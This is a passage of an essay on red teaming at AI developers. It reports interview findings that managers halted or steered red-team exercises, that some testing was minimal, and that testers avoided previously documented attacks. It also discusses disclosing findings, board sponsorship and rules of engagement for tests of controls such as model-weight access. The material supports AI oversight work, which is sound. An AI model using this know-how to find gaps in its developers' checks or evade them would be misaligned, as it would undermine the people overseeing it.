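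Ren and colleagues identify three dynamics that weaken the testing, the first of which is organizational resistance. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding is expensive to fix. One team discovered that it could pause the sensors that fed a weather prediction system, and the defenders, known as the blue team, had no way to repair the flaw. The red team's leaders ordered it to stop. "They want the blue team to win," one of its testers said. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise at wanting the defenders to win.

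Some companies did only enough to satisfy regulators, a practice Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". One tester on a government project checked whether the model would produce any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company was content to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since that was enough to avoid regulators' attention.

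In the third dynamic, organizational inertia, red teams find too little because of how the company sets up their work. One interviewee said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults where the developers expected them. A manager told another tester to be imaginative and avoid attacks already documented online, assuming engineers had fixed those, so nobody would find out if an old attack still worked.

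The study covers model red teams that look mainly for harm to users, and it gives the testers' side of each dispute. It can't show how common these problems are, or whether they are equally severe at the largest AI developers. But resistance could well be worse in organizational red teaming, because a finding may be about a named executive instead of a model's answer. Minimal compliance is also a risk wherever a rule requires an exercise without saying what it must test. Inertia is a reason to bring in new testers from time to time. Outside testers need protection too, because both testers whose bosses wanted the defenders to win worked for firms that other companies had hired.

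### Publication and secrecy

If a company keeps its results to itself, outsiders have to take its word that its controls work, and executives can leave a problem unfixed without anyone noticing. Publication also affects competitors. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers judge acceptable risk partly by what rivals have released, so evidence that a rival follows its safety procedures could ease the pressure to cut corners.

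The arguments for secrecy are also serious. A detailed account of how testers reached a decoy file would help a thief reach the real one. Staff may be less open with testers if they expect to read about their mistakes in the news. Written findings, like candid reports of near misses, can also help someone who sues the company. Homewood and colleagues warn that a finding could count as evidence of negligence if the company failed to respond appropriately.

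A company can reduce the legal risk by having a law firm run the review, since attorney-client privilege often protects what the firm learns. This may encourage staff to speak freely, but it also makes bad results easier to hide. Fear of negligence claims is a better reason to fix problems quickly than to avoid putting findings in writing, because the legal danger comes largely from knowing about a problem and not acting. That fear is also a reason to keep draft findings private until someone has checked them.

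One compromise is to publish a summary that counts the open findings. For example, a developer could report that six exercises in a year produced 14 findings, and that five are still open, two of them serious and the oldest 140 days old. An attacker would learn little from this, but the board and the public could see whether repairs were keeping up with new findings. Managers could make the figures look better by merging findings or calling them minor, so the testers should set the severity and write the summary. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers in finance often write the summaries themselves.

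The company can also give a regulator a full report in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend a redacted version for the public and the complete one for the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would depend on the regulator to act on what it learns, and Anthropic's experience suggests that oversight powers can go unused. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an external review of Risk Reports in April 2026 but had not used it by August, according to The Next Web.

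Publishing after the repair gives outsiders the details once they are less useful to an attacker, but a company can delay publication by delaying the repair. To prevent this, the company and the testers could set a deadline, such as 90 days after the finding, after which the testers may disclose that a serious problem exists, even if the details must wait. They should also agree beforehand which records each side will release, or they may end up arguing in public over what happened, as Cathedral and Anthropic did.

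A developer could combine all three compromises. The regulator, if there is one, would receive each serious finding immediately. The public would get the count every year and the details of each problem after the developer fixes it.

### The authority a test needs

Each test needs a sponsor who ranks above every team it covers. The chief executive could sponsor a test of who can copy the weights. But at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports, so a test of that approval would need a board member as its sponsor. Schuett cites research on computer system audits, which found that auditors need support from senior management, enough time and a clear scope. Relying on senior managers for support is awkward when they are being tested, so the board should set the testers' budget.

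The sponsor and the testers should sign the rules of engagement before the test begins. These rules should limit what managers may do to the test as well as what the testers may do. If someone on the control team stops an exercise, the sponsor should hear the reason the next day. A manager who wants to remove a system from the scope should have to ask the sponsor in writing. Under such a rule, someone above the angry leaders in the weather case would at least have learned that the flaw existed.

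As in the tabletop exercise, each finding then needs a deadline, a named owner with the authority and budget to fix the problem, and someone else to check the repair. The company must decide what has to wait until the problem is fixed. Homewood and colleagues set out three options for a company that breaks its own safety framework: delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The middle option suits organizational tests best. If a halted training run can restart by itself, the company should fix that before it starts its next large run, but an outdated phone number in a rarely used plan needn't hold up a release.

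Sometimes the owner will conclude, perhaps rightly, that a repair is not worth making. The owner should then ask the sponsor to accept the risk in writing for a limited period, and the finding should stay in the published count of open findings.
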